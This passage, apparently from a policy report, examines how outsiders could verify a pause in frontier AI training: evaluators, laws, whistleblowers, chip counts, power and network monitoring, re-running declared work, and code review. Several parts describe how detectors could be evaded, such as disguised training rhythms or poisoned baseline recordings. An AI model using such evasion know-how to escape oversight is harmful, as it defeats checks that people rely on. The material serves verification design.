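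OpenAI's plans are less clear. In a 9 October statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. Unless those contracts include access to training records, the assessors may be able to judge a model's behaviour but not whether a pause is real.

Both companies choose their own evaluators, which makes independence difficult. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work, even though Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious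 incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report from the Hugging Face investigation.

The companies' fear of leaks could also make a joint pause harder to check. The Indian Express reported that they had discussed having employees observe the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Staff may be less frank with evaluators when a colleague is listening. If Anthropic and OpenAI paused together, the second measure would prevent any single person from checking both companies by the same standard.

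Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly verify or refute them. Apollo designed this format for the risk of models secretly working against their developers, but it would also suit a pause well. A company could claim that "no job has pretrained a new base model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP since 1 November", which an evaluator can test much more easily than a general promise to pace development.

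### The White House accord, state laws and securities law

The White House accord of September 2026 will bring auditors into more companies. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each supposed to have an internal team and an outside auditor overseeing the safety of their models, according to CNA (2026). They also committed to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027 for internal controls, which are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance. The one-page accord doesn't require a pause or set out how the reviews should work, so an auditor would examine a pause only if the company asked. Anthropic's delay could be over before its board committee first meets.

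State laws apply to a pause only indirectly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and forbids materially false statements about how they follow it or manage catastrophic risks. A company that announced a pause for safety reasons and secretly kept training might therefore break the law, though a prosecutor would need evidence of the training. The law doesn't require an outside audit. New York's amended RAISE Act probably works in much the same way.

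Illinois requires audits of whether developers follow their own safety rules, but an auditor will examine a pause only if those rules include it. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay, so the company would have to add it to the framework it files under state law for such an audit to cover it. Federal law could also override the audit requirement. A draft bill that Anthropic promoted in Congress would have overridden state rules on third-party evaluation, according to Tech Trenches, although a member of the company's policy staff later said Anthropic would revise that language. Amodei's November proposal would instead use federal law to require evaluators embedded in companies, modeled on the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff.

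Since listing its shares on 19 November, Anthropic has also been subject to securities law that prohibits misleading investors about facts that matter to them. If the company told investors in December that pretraining had not begun when it had, shareholders could sue and regulators could investigate. A statement that training will start in January is safer for the company, because American law gives listed companies some protection for honest forecasts. Securities law doesn't oblige anyone to pause, and the accountants who audit a company's finances don't normally read its training logs. OpenAI postponed its share offering, so it has to disclose less.

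| Check | Does it cover a pause? | A change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| **METR's review of Anthropic's speed** | No | Publish when runs start as well as when they end |
| **METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI** | No | Return before training resumes |
| **Embedded evaluators** | They could, with access to job records | Report on one dated, specific claim |
| **Auditors and board committees under the accord** | Not expressly | Have the board add announced pauses to the review |
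| **State safety and audit laws** | Only through the safety framework or a ban on false statements | Write the pause into the framework |
| **Securities law** | Only if the company misleads investors | State in each quarterly report whether the run has begun |

### Employees as witnesses

An employee may know about a hidden training run without any of these audits. Engineers have to prepare the data, repair the machines and watch the results, and it is difficult to keep all of them from noticing what the model is for. If nobody comes forward during a pause, that is some evidence that the company is complying, and the evidence is stronger if employees would be likely to report a violation.

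Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a pause is a sham, and a 50% chance that someone would expose a sham within six weeks. After six weeks of silence, the estimate should fall to about 11%. If fear among employees lowers the chance of exposure to 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 17%.

California's SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or is creating a specific and substantial danger. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The act doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients, and it may not protect a technician who sees that a supposedly idle cluster is running. Breaking a voluntary pause doesn't necessarily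 violate the act.

Federal law also protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the SEC can pay them a share of large penalties. Someone at Anthropic who knew of a false statement about the delay could therefore report it fairly safely.

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and defended the decision (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026; CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*,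 2026). Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The public can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not released the evidence. No one has suggested that the dispute was about a training pause.

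OpenAI's dismissal of three employees could still affect how much staff tell an auditor, even if the company had good grounds for it. Almost any company would consider the existence of an unannounced training run sensitive information, and an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs may decide not to mention it. A pause agreement could reduce this risk by explicitly allowing staff to tell the evaluator about any training job without asking permission. METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, so that managers are not present when the evaluator asks what the chips are being used for.

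## Checking a pause from outside: chips, power and workloads

A rival government can't rely on a company to give it access to its sites and records, as an embedded evaluator does. Suppose the United States and China agree to pause all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and each thinks the other may cheat. Each has to find the other's AI chips and then learn what they are running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate goals. Inspectors could check every job in every declared data centre and still miss a run in an undeclared one.

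### Counting the chips

Inspectors can follow chips from the factory, or they can look for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow the chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, secret data centres may be hard to spot, and better methods of distributed training (in which separate sites train one model together) could let a cheater do without a large building. The bookkeeping for each country is a stocktake:

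chips to find = chips at the start + chips made or imported − chips exported or scrapped

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes that the leading chip producers hand over their production and sales records. Inspectors would compare the totals with the chips that each side declares. The commentary argues that the industry is so concentrated that both governments could count the chips confidently. The argument is convincing for new chips, provided that a country with its own factories opens them to foreign inspectors. The number of existing chips is harder to establish, because some will have passed through several owners before counting began.

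Inspectors who miss even a small share of chips could miss enough for a large training run. If the world has 10 million AI chips and inspectors locate 99% of them, 100,000 are missing. The example cluster in the earlier sections has that many chips and could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

Counting chips at a declared site is easier. With eight chips in each server, 100,000 chips fill 12,500 servers. If an inspector can check one server a minute, a team of ten would finish in about three working days. The inspectors would then set up cameras to make sure no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think such visits could begin immediately if governments granted access. Inspectors would learn how many chips there are and where, but nothing about the models.

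### From chips to megawatts

Electricity use gives inspectors a second way to count. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume that a chip draws up to 850 watts for its work, plus 250 watts of constant overhead. On those figures:

100,000 chips × 1,100 watts = 110 megawatts

If a site with 100,000 declared chips drew 165 megawatts, inspectors would have to ask whether it held another 50,000 chips or just had very inefficient cooling. This estimate of the number of chips is approximate, since chips differ and many sites use more power for cooling than the example assumes.

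To search for an undeclared site, analysts can start with the training run they are concerned about and estimate what it would require. The table is based on the same power use and chip speed as the earlier examples, with chips reaching 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Size of hidden run | If it takes 90 days | If it takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| **10²⁶ FLOP** | 32,000 chips, 35 megawatts | 7,900 chips, 8.7 megawatts |
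| **10²⁵ FLOP** | 3,200 chips, 3.5 megawatts | 790 chips, 0.9 megawatts |
| **10²⁴ FLOP** | 320 chips, 0.35 megawatts | 79 chips, 0.09 megawatts |

The largest of these sites, at 35 megawatts, would use as much electricity as about 29,000 American homes. It would need a high-voltage connection, transformers and rows of cooling equipment. Nearly all of its electricity would turn into heat that has to escape outdoors, where a satellite's infrared camera may detect it. The smallest site, at 0.09 megawatts, would use as much electricity as about 70 homes and could fit in an ordinary office building.

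As a rough judgement, a site becomes hard to conceal at around 10 megawatts, or about 9,000 chips, although heavy industry nearby could hide a larger site. A cheater that stayed just below that size would need more than ten months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about three days for one of 10²⁴. Satellite images and electricity records can therefore help enforce a high limit, but on their own they are nearly useless for enforcing one as low as the MIRI draft's. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several smaller sites, each with about 5,000 chips and drawing 5.5 megawatts, might be able to share one run, which is another reason to track the chips themselves.

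Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence from intelligence agencies, interviews with staff and whistleblowers. These sources work better against large projects, which need more people. If each of 200 people who knew about a secret site had an independent 1% chance of exposing it within a year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did, compared with 18% for 20 people. A state can lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and frightening the rest, so Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear.

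### Why construction makes the count harder

If a pause covers training but allows construction, inspectors have more to track every month. Suppose the world's stock of chips grows 2.2-fold in a year, from 10 million to 22 million, which is the rate Epoch AI estimated for the value of OpenAI's compute. If inspectors still locate 99%, the number missing rises from 100,000 to 220,000, which could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 13 days instead of 29. The records would also go out of date faster, because about two million chips would arrive between 90-day updates of the MIRI draft's register.

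Allowing some construction also makes illegal construction harder to detect. A satellite photograph of a new data centre is evidence of a violation if all construction is banned, but if companies are legally building dozens, analysts have to identify any that are unauthorised. Parties that want construction to continue could require builders to register each site before construction starts, and let inspectors count the chips as they arrive.

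### How training differs from other work

Workload classification means using measurements to infer whether chips are training a model, serving users or doing something else. It is possible because inference only involves making predictions, while training also involves calculating and applying changes to the model's weights.

In a large training run, all the chips calculate intensively and then exchange their results before the next step. Kimpson and colleagues model this as a cycle that repeats about once a second, with power roughly 30% lower during the exchange. Inference is less regular because customers send requests at unpredictable times. Reading a prompt takes a short burst of intense calculation, while the speed of writing the answer depends mainly on how fast the chips can read the model's weights from memory.

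| Work | Network traffic | Power | Memory | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large training run** | Heavy exchange across all the chips at every step | Regular rise and fall | Weights, their proposed adjustments and usually running averages | Weeks or months |
| **Inference** | Heavy only within the group that runs one copy of the model | Irregular, following demand | Weights and the text of current requests in processed form | Continuous |
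| **Burn-in of single nodes** | Little between nodes | High and often steady | Often filled on purpose | Hours |
| **Burn-in of a whole cluster** | Can match training | Can match training | Can match training | Hours or days |
| **Small experiments** | Heavy within a small group | Like training, but a small share of the site | Like training, for a smaller model | Minutes to days |

RL doesn't fit neatly into any row, because generating attempts looks like inference. A monitor that averages over a long period might therefore fail to distinguish an RL run from a chatbot serving many users.

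### What power measurements can identify

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested several classifiers on readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, with up to eight chips working together. The readings don't reveal the model or its data, but they are only as trustworthy as the chip and the software that report them.

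An outside probe avoids that problem because the inspector owns it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the chip running 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI, five seconds at a time. Training stood out most when the chip updated the weights, because it briefly drew less power while it waited for its memory.

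In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe but recorded the work that the operator was allowed to do and had the detector raise an alarm at anything unlike it, instead of showing the detector examples of training. Separately, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter on the power supply of an entire site and looked for the regular rhythm of training, which requires only two readings a second.

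| Test | Result on undisguised work | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| **Rahman and Tajdari**: built-in readings | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.1% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases |
| **Gargiulo and Kulp**: probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detection in the hardest case, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| **Kimpson**: probe and recordings of permitted work | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected |
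| **Kimpson and colleagues**: simulated site meter | At least 96% detection, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% of runs detected within a day |

These figures are encouraging, but even a low false-alarm rate can produce too many false alarms at a large site. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier checked 100,000 chips that were all serving customers, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. Inspectors would have to look for flags that persist or appear on many connected chips at once. These measurements are also very new. As of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) had found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power.

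The results may also not carry over to other settings. Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to new recordings from the same type of chip. One classifier labelled every sample of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. An inspector could not have predicted these results from the original accuracy figures alone.

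The site meter has had the least realistic test, since its data came from a simulated data centre. One advantage for a pause that allows preparation is that the method could still detect whether a large run was under way while eight small training jobs ran constantly in the background. However, the smallest hidden run in the simulations took 20% of the site's AI power, while the slow run in the previous section's example used only 6.9% of the chips. To catch a run that small, inspectors might have to put separate meters on smaller parts of the site.

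The most effective way of disguising a training run from the meter escaped detection for a full day in 13% of the simulated runs, but in small-scale tests it nearly doubled the compute needed for training. A cheater would need nearly twice as many hidden chips or nearly twice as much time, either of which would make discovery by other means more likely.

### Lawful work that looks like training

None of these methods measures whether a developer has gained a better model. Kimpson's detector raised an alarm at every sample of a training job that discarded all its changes to the weights. A hardware test that trains a throwaway model would also set it off. The site meter responds to any load whose rhythm resembles that of training, such as a repeated calculation unrelated to AI or requests arriving at regular intervals. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which calls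 for an explanation but doesn't prove a violation.

The obvious remedy is to declare each hardware test in advance and record what it looks like, but this can make the detector miss real training. In Kimpson's experiment, once ordinary training made up about 7% of the recordings of permitted work, the detector missed all further training of that kind because it had learned to treat it as normal. A developer could cause the same failure dishonestly by training while inspectors made their recordings. The detector would then appear to work but raise no alarm, so inspectors should watch the recordings being made and occasionally run known training to check that the alarm sounds.

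A pause that permits small experiments has this problem from the start, because the permitted work includes training. The most practical solution is to restrict experiments and hardware tests to designated chips, where inspectors check them by other means, and use the detector on chips that should only be serving customers. Developers would lose some flexibility because they could no longer use spare chips for experiments overnight.

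### Sensors on network links

A network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable, could show inspectors which chips are working together. During training, groups of chips that each hold a copy of the model must share proposed adjustments to its weights. If the model has 10¹² weights and each adjustment takes two bytes, each group has about 2 terabytes to share at each step. During inference, separate groups exchange little more than text.

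At one step a second, 2 terabytes per step adds up to more than 170 petabytes a day, which is too much to store. The data would also be extremely sensitive, because anyone who had all the adjustments could follow how the weights changed. A tap can instead store a fingerprint, which is a short code calculated from the data that changes if any of the data changes. Inspectors can later check whether a declared job produces the same fingerprint.

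*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a schematic design for a gateway that would do this for traffic entering and leaving a cluster. A gateway at the edge doesn't monitor traffic between the chips inside, so a forbidden run could in principle go undetected within the cluster. Baker and colleagues describe taps between the chips, which would reveal more. Some versions could be added to existing equipment, but the most secure would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

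### Re-running a sample of declared work

Fingerprints become more useful when inspectors can repeat the work. The operator declares every job and saves its code, data and starting weights. After the work is finished, inspectors choose some moments at random and rerun those parts on a cluster that both governments trust. If the result matches the fingerprint from the tap, the job was probably what the operator said it was.

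This method can recognise a lawful hardware test, which power measurements can't. Inspectors can see that the data was random, repeat a short stretch of the test and confirm that the weights changed as expected. This requires predictable calculations, but chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers, so inspectors have to control the order or decide how much difference to accept.

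The amount of work to repeat can be small. In the previous section's example, 65 randomly chosen chip-hours gave a 99% chance of sampling a hidden run that used 6.9% of capacity. An eight-chip server could repeat that much work in about eight hours, although a large job would need many chips at once to hold the model.

Re-running declared work shows that it took place. To show that the chips did no other work, inspectors still have to compare the declared work with the chips' capacity, as in compute accounting. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chips could do at full speed. Based on measurements of older Nvidia A100 chips, the share was 116% in the worst case. It can exceed 100% because hidden work might use less precise numbers, which the chips process faster.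 Where inspectors could repeat the declared work and observe how the chips were running, the share fell to 5.9% in the most favourable case.

Over six weeks, the 100,000 chips in the example could perform 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed. The worst case leaves room for 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of hidden work, several times the limit in the illustrative clause. The best case leaves room for 2.1 × 10²⁵, which is well below that limit but twice a limit of 10²⁵. A power meter alone is therefore very weak evidence of total compute, but a meter combined with re-running could be enough for a pause with a high limit.

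The drawback is that the trusted cluster would have to hold a developer's code, data and weights, at least briefly, and both governments would have to believe that nothing could leak from it. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* proposes that the parties agree on a few narrow claims to check, for example that certain chips run only inference, and keep weights, training data and customer data hidden from each other.

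### Limits on links between groups of chips

Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still serve customers. A group that writes 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 0.4 megabytes a second, well below an illustrative limit of 10 megabytes a second. At that limit, sending the 2 terabytes from one training step would take 2.3 days.

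A single group of 128 chips is too small for a frontier run, because at the speeds used above it would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. It would need only seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the MIRI draft's limit would require smaller groups or additional checks. New training methods that exchange data less often could also weaken the restriction, so the parties would have to revise it as those methods improved.

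Link limits are unusually well suited to a pause that allows preparation. Engineers can test every node and rack, serve customers with the new chips, and run small experiments within a group of chips. They can't rehearse a frontier run across the whole cluster without removing the limits. Inspectors can check whether the limits have been removed by examining cables and switches, so no one has to reveal any code. However, engineers could still use the groups to generate synthetic data or RL attempts and send them out as text for use after the pause.

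### Security features on the chips

Some chips already have built-in protections, which companies use for ordinary cybersecurity. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and confidential computing shields a job's data from the machine's owner. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually log what each chip does and give inspectors the smallest margin of error of any method. But a government would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, which may be based in the rival country, and owners might have to replace chips that are too easy to tamper with. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier depends on the same kind of protection.

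A chip could also help prove where it is. It would use a secret key stored inside it to answer a signal from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Using several servers could narrow the area. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place, so the method is only as reliable as the chip's physical security.

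Another option is to add a secure processor beside an existing chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control which other chips the chip can communicate with. A tamper-proof enclosure would destroy the chip if somebody tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that, once a serious project began, engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. Installing the processors in millions of machines would take more time.

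### Inspectors in place of equipment

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that governments don't need to wait for any of this. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the other country's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings and permission to read messages, code and computing records. They could examine the largest computing jobs directly and ask staff about them. The commentary calls this whole-lab inspection and compares it to how American and Russian inspectors counted each other's nuclear warheads.

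Placing a rival's staff in a company's office would expose almost everything the company knows. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that the additional loss would be small because companies already leak through staff who change jobs, espionage and hacking. That may be true of general methods, but a company would probably see a great difference between occasional theft and a rival's constant presence. The commentary also overstates the case when it describes spotting forbidden runs as largely trivial. METR and Redwood took three visits to get a more complete set of transcripts from OpenAI, even though OpenAI had invited them.

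Even so, many of the technical tools exist to limit what inspectors learn, so a government frightened enough to let them learn more can begin verification sooner. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors at known companies would still miss an undeclared site, so they can't replace the chip count.

### Which tools are ready

Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) reports that a small group of engineers is building technology that could make a slowdown possible. Amodo, a hardware firm, is working on a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips, but has not announced when the system will be ready. The table shows how far each tool had come by late 2026.

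| Tool | Status | Secrets at risk | Estimated time to readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip counts and site inspections** | Possible with existing methods | Number and location of chips | Immediate, with access |
| **Satellite images and power records** | Exist | Location and size of sites | Available |
| **Power sensors** | Tested on single chips; simulated for whole sites | Kind of work, and perhaps the model's design | No date announced |
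| **Network taps** | Pilot on one rack; gateway at the design stage | Potentially all traffic, unless the tap keeps only fingerprints | No date announced |
| **Re-running declared work** | Pilot on one rack | Code, data and weights, if the trusted cluster leaks | No date announced |
| **Link limits** | Proposed | Very little | Probably only minor changes to existing technology |
| **Added secure processor** | Proposed | Contents of the chip's memory, if the processor leaks | Under two years to design and test |
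| **Built-in chip features** | Basic versions exist; versions for inspectors are proposed | Records of each chip's activity | Years, with possible replacement of chips |
| **Whole-lab inspection** | Proposed | Almost everything | Quick, once governments agree |

Scher and Thiergart judge that most verification methods need years of research, and that general judgement is the best guide for the tools without a date. A pause starting in early 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on chip counts, power records and people, perhaps with link limits at the largest sites.

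The dates also depend on how well the tools withstand attack. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the technical tools until researchers make substantial progress. So far, the same people have usually designed both the detectors and the disguises, and Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to the detector. Lucid Computing, a start-up, now runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools. According to Amodo, the attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including the failures.

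## Checking limits on small experiments and algorithm research

Power meters and satellite photographs can reveal a large training run because it uses thousands of chips, but the research that makes such a run more efficient may need very few. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer reported experiments on a single machine with eight chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that these experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples could do that much computation in one second, and a modern eight-chip server could do it in about three and a half hours.

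The results are even harder to find than the experiments. A trained model takes up storage, but a new training method may be a few lines of code or an idea that a researcher remembers until the pause ends.

### What makes research easier or harder to check

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research, without specifying which kinds. Like Barnett, he works at MIRI, and he uses MIRI's draft treaty as the setting.

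Researchers have to test most ideas on chips, but about half of the methods Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. Larger tests are easier to find, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. The small number of people who can advance the frontier, probably thousands or tens of thousands, also helps inspectors. Most people also obey the law, and Scher guesses that criminalizing this research would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

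Automating research could help both those trying to hide it and those inspecting for it. Copies of an AI model are easier to hide than a team of scientists, but people object less to constant surveillance of software. Inspectors who knew about the chips running an AI system could also read the text it produces as it works through a problem. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that propose a change to a small training program, edit the code, run the experiment and use the result to choose the next change. In those trials, the agents mostly combined known techniques and invented nothing as new as the transformer.

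Scher groups 28 possible mechanisms by their target:

| Target | Number | Examples | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret projects** | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Several could start soon; lie detection is unreliable |
| **Declared organisations** | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, monitoring software on work devices, review before publication | Signed statements of compliance are easy; automated code review needs safeguards against tampering |
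| **Declared chips** | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what AI models write | Significant research needed |
| **Spread of AI models and methods** | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research from being built or stolen | Nobody can yet set a reliable upper bound on a model's abilities |

Five of the 28 mechanisms, including all three in the last group, prevent violations without producing evidence of them, so they are not verification in the usual sense. Scher also warns that some mechanisms may prove undesirable, since governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress lawful research. Monitoring software and sting operations seem to carry much more of that risk than whistleblowing, which carries little.

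### Code review

An AI system would read all the code at an organisation likely to do restricted research, and perhaps its experiment logs and documents. It would report only possible violations, such as a program that contains a new training algorithm, so inspectors would not normally see the organisation's other work.

How much privacy this gives depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes to its code each week and the system wrongly flags 1% of them. Inspectors would have to examine 100 permitted changes a week, some of which would contain trade secrets. They would also have to be sure that the system checked every change and that nobody had manipulated it into approving a forbidden one.

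Code review is more useful when a developer tries to apply an idea. A secret project may discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it needs a large cluster to train a frontier model, and inspectors can monitor large clusters. Scher therefore suggests checking training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods.

The parties to a temporary pause could adapt this. On the first day, the developer would give an evaluator a fingerprint of its code, which reveals nothing about the contents. Before the first run after the pause, the developer would show the evaluator the new code and the old code, which must match the fingerprint. The evaluator could then see what had changed, but not when someone thought of the change, since an engineer could have an idea during the pause and not write it down until the pause ended.

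### Whistleblowers under an international agreement

A whistleblower can report research that exists only in conversations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report violations in good faith, as well as relatives put at risk. It would also protect a technician whom California's law may not cover. The treaty would void any confidentiality agreement that prevented a report, and member states would offer asylum and arrange safe travel.

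Scher also suggests strong incentives for whistleblowers. The SEC, for example, pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The treaty's drafters did not include payments, because people might see them as rewards for citizens who betray their own countries.

Whistleblowing intrudes little on ordinary staff's privacy, since nobody has to watch them. It could seriously compromise trade secrets, however, because a useful report may have to describe the forbidden method. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, so an engineer's report of a forbidden method in California could reveal that method to China.

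Small teams are also less likely to contain a whistleblower. Under the previous section's assumption that each member has a 1% chance per year of exposing the project, a team of five has only about a 5% chance of exposure within a year. A project that uses AI agents instead of researchers would have even fewer potential witnesses.

### Searches under warrant

A search can turn up details that a whistleblower doesn't know. Researchers usually record their ideas and experiments, so their computers may show what they tried, when, and whether it worked. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. He points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection that the other country may not refuse, though no member has ever used this right.

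The inspections in the draft treaty are weaker. The executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, must approve each one by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories. The host country then has 24 hours to grant access, during which officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would help if someone tried to remove a rack of chips, but would do little to stop a researcher from deleting files, although missing records could be suspicious.

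A search is the most intrusive of the three methods. Inspectors could see private messages and unrelated commercial work before finding anything relevant. The draft would require them to pass on only what concerns the treaty, and would limit inspections to 20 a year in each country. These limits would protect companies, but they also mean that inspectors would need a good tip before searching.

When a company pauses voluntarily, none of this is available without its consent. An embedded evaluator could review code and interview researchers but could not search an employee's home.

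### How much compute a new method needs

Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining improvements in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and asked which ones researchers could have developed under a cap on computing. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap on total computation of about 10²¹ FLOP, the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

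Nine of the 36 took a negligible amount of computation. Some were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so researchers didn't have to train a whole model to show that they worked. They could still need many chips. One method for spreading a model's training across machines briefly used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s, so a cap on chips might have stopped it even though a cap on FLOP would not have.

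Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, not failed attempts or later tests at larger scale, so the true totals are higher. But researchers had little reason to limit their computation and could probably have used less. The computation used to develop new methods has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median for methods that need substantial computation will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a cap below that level might slow progress more than it would have in the past.

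### Whether small results carry over

A small experiment can understate how much a method helps at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, using models of up to 29 million weights. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance, but 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated to much larger models and attributed 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (measured on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that some methods help with little compute, but that the most valuable ones need a lot.

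Small experiments can also make a method look better than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers, the procedures that decide how to adjust a model's weights. The speed advantage of the best ones over the standard choice shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion weights they were only 1.1 times as fast. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that a method that improves a model with 100 million weights may not improve one with 7 billion.

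Methods can also save less compute in combination than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from separate improvements and expected a 21.7-fold saving in compute, but all the improvements together gave a 7.9-fold saving. A developer limited to small experiments can therefore discover a valuable method without knowing how much compute it would save when combined with others.

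### Whether a cap would slow research

A cap on the size of each experiment would do little to slow discovery at a large company, since the example cluster can run hundreds of small experiments a day. The cap would mainly prevent the larger tests that show which ideas still work at scale. In a short pause, the developer could postpone those tests. A test of 10²⁴ FLOP would take the whole cluster about seven hours, so twenty of them would take about six days. After a six-week cap, the developer might therefore need about a week to catch up on testing. In a ban lasting years, the same cap would matter more, because nobody could lawfully run the large tests during that time.

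Limiting the total compute for experiments would probably have more effect, and inspectors could check compliance with compute accounting at declared sites. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, so a limit could cut a good deal of compute.

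Nobody knows how much such a cut would slow progress, because researchers might make up for it by choosing their experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* using the spending of four AI companies. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which shows how readily companies replace researchers with compute, or the reverse, as relative prices change. A value above 1 means the two are substitutes, while a value near 0 means progress needs both in nearly fixed proportions.

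In their first model, the elasticity was 2.58, so good researchers could largely replace compute. Their second model assumes that experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve:

near-frontier experiments = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute

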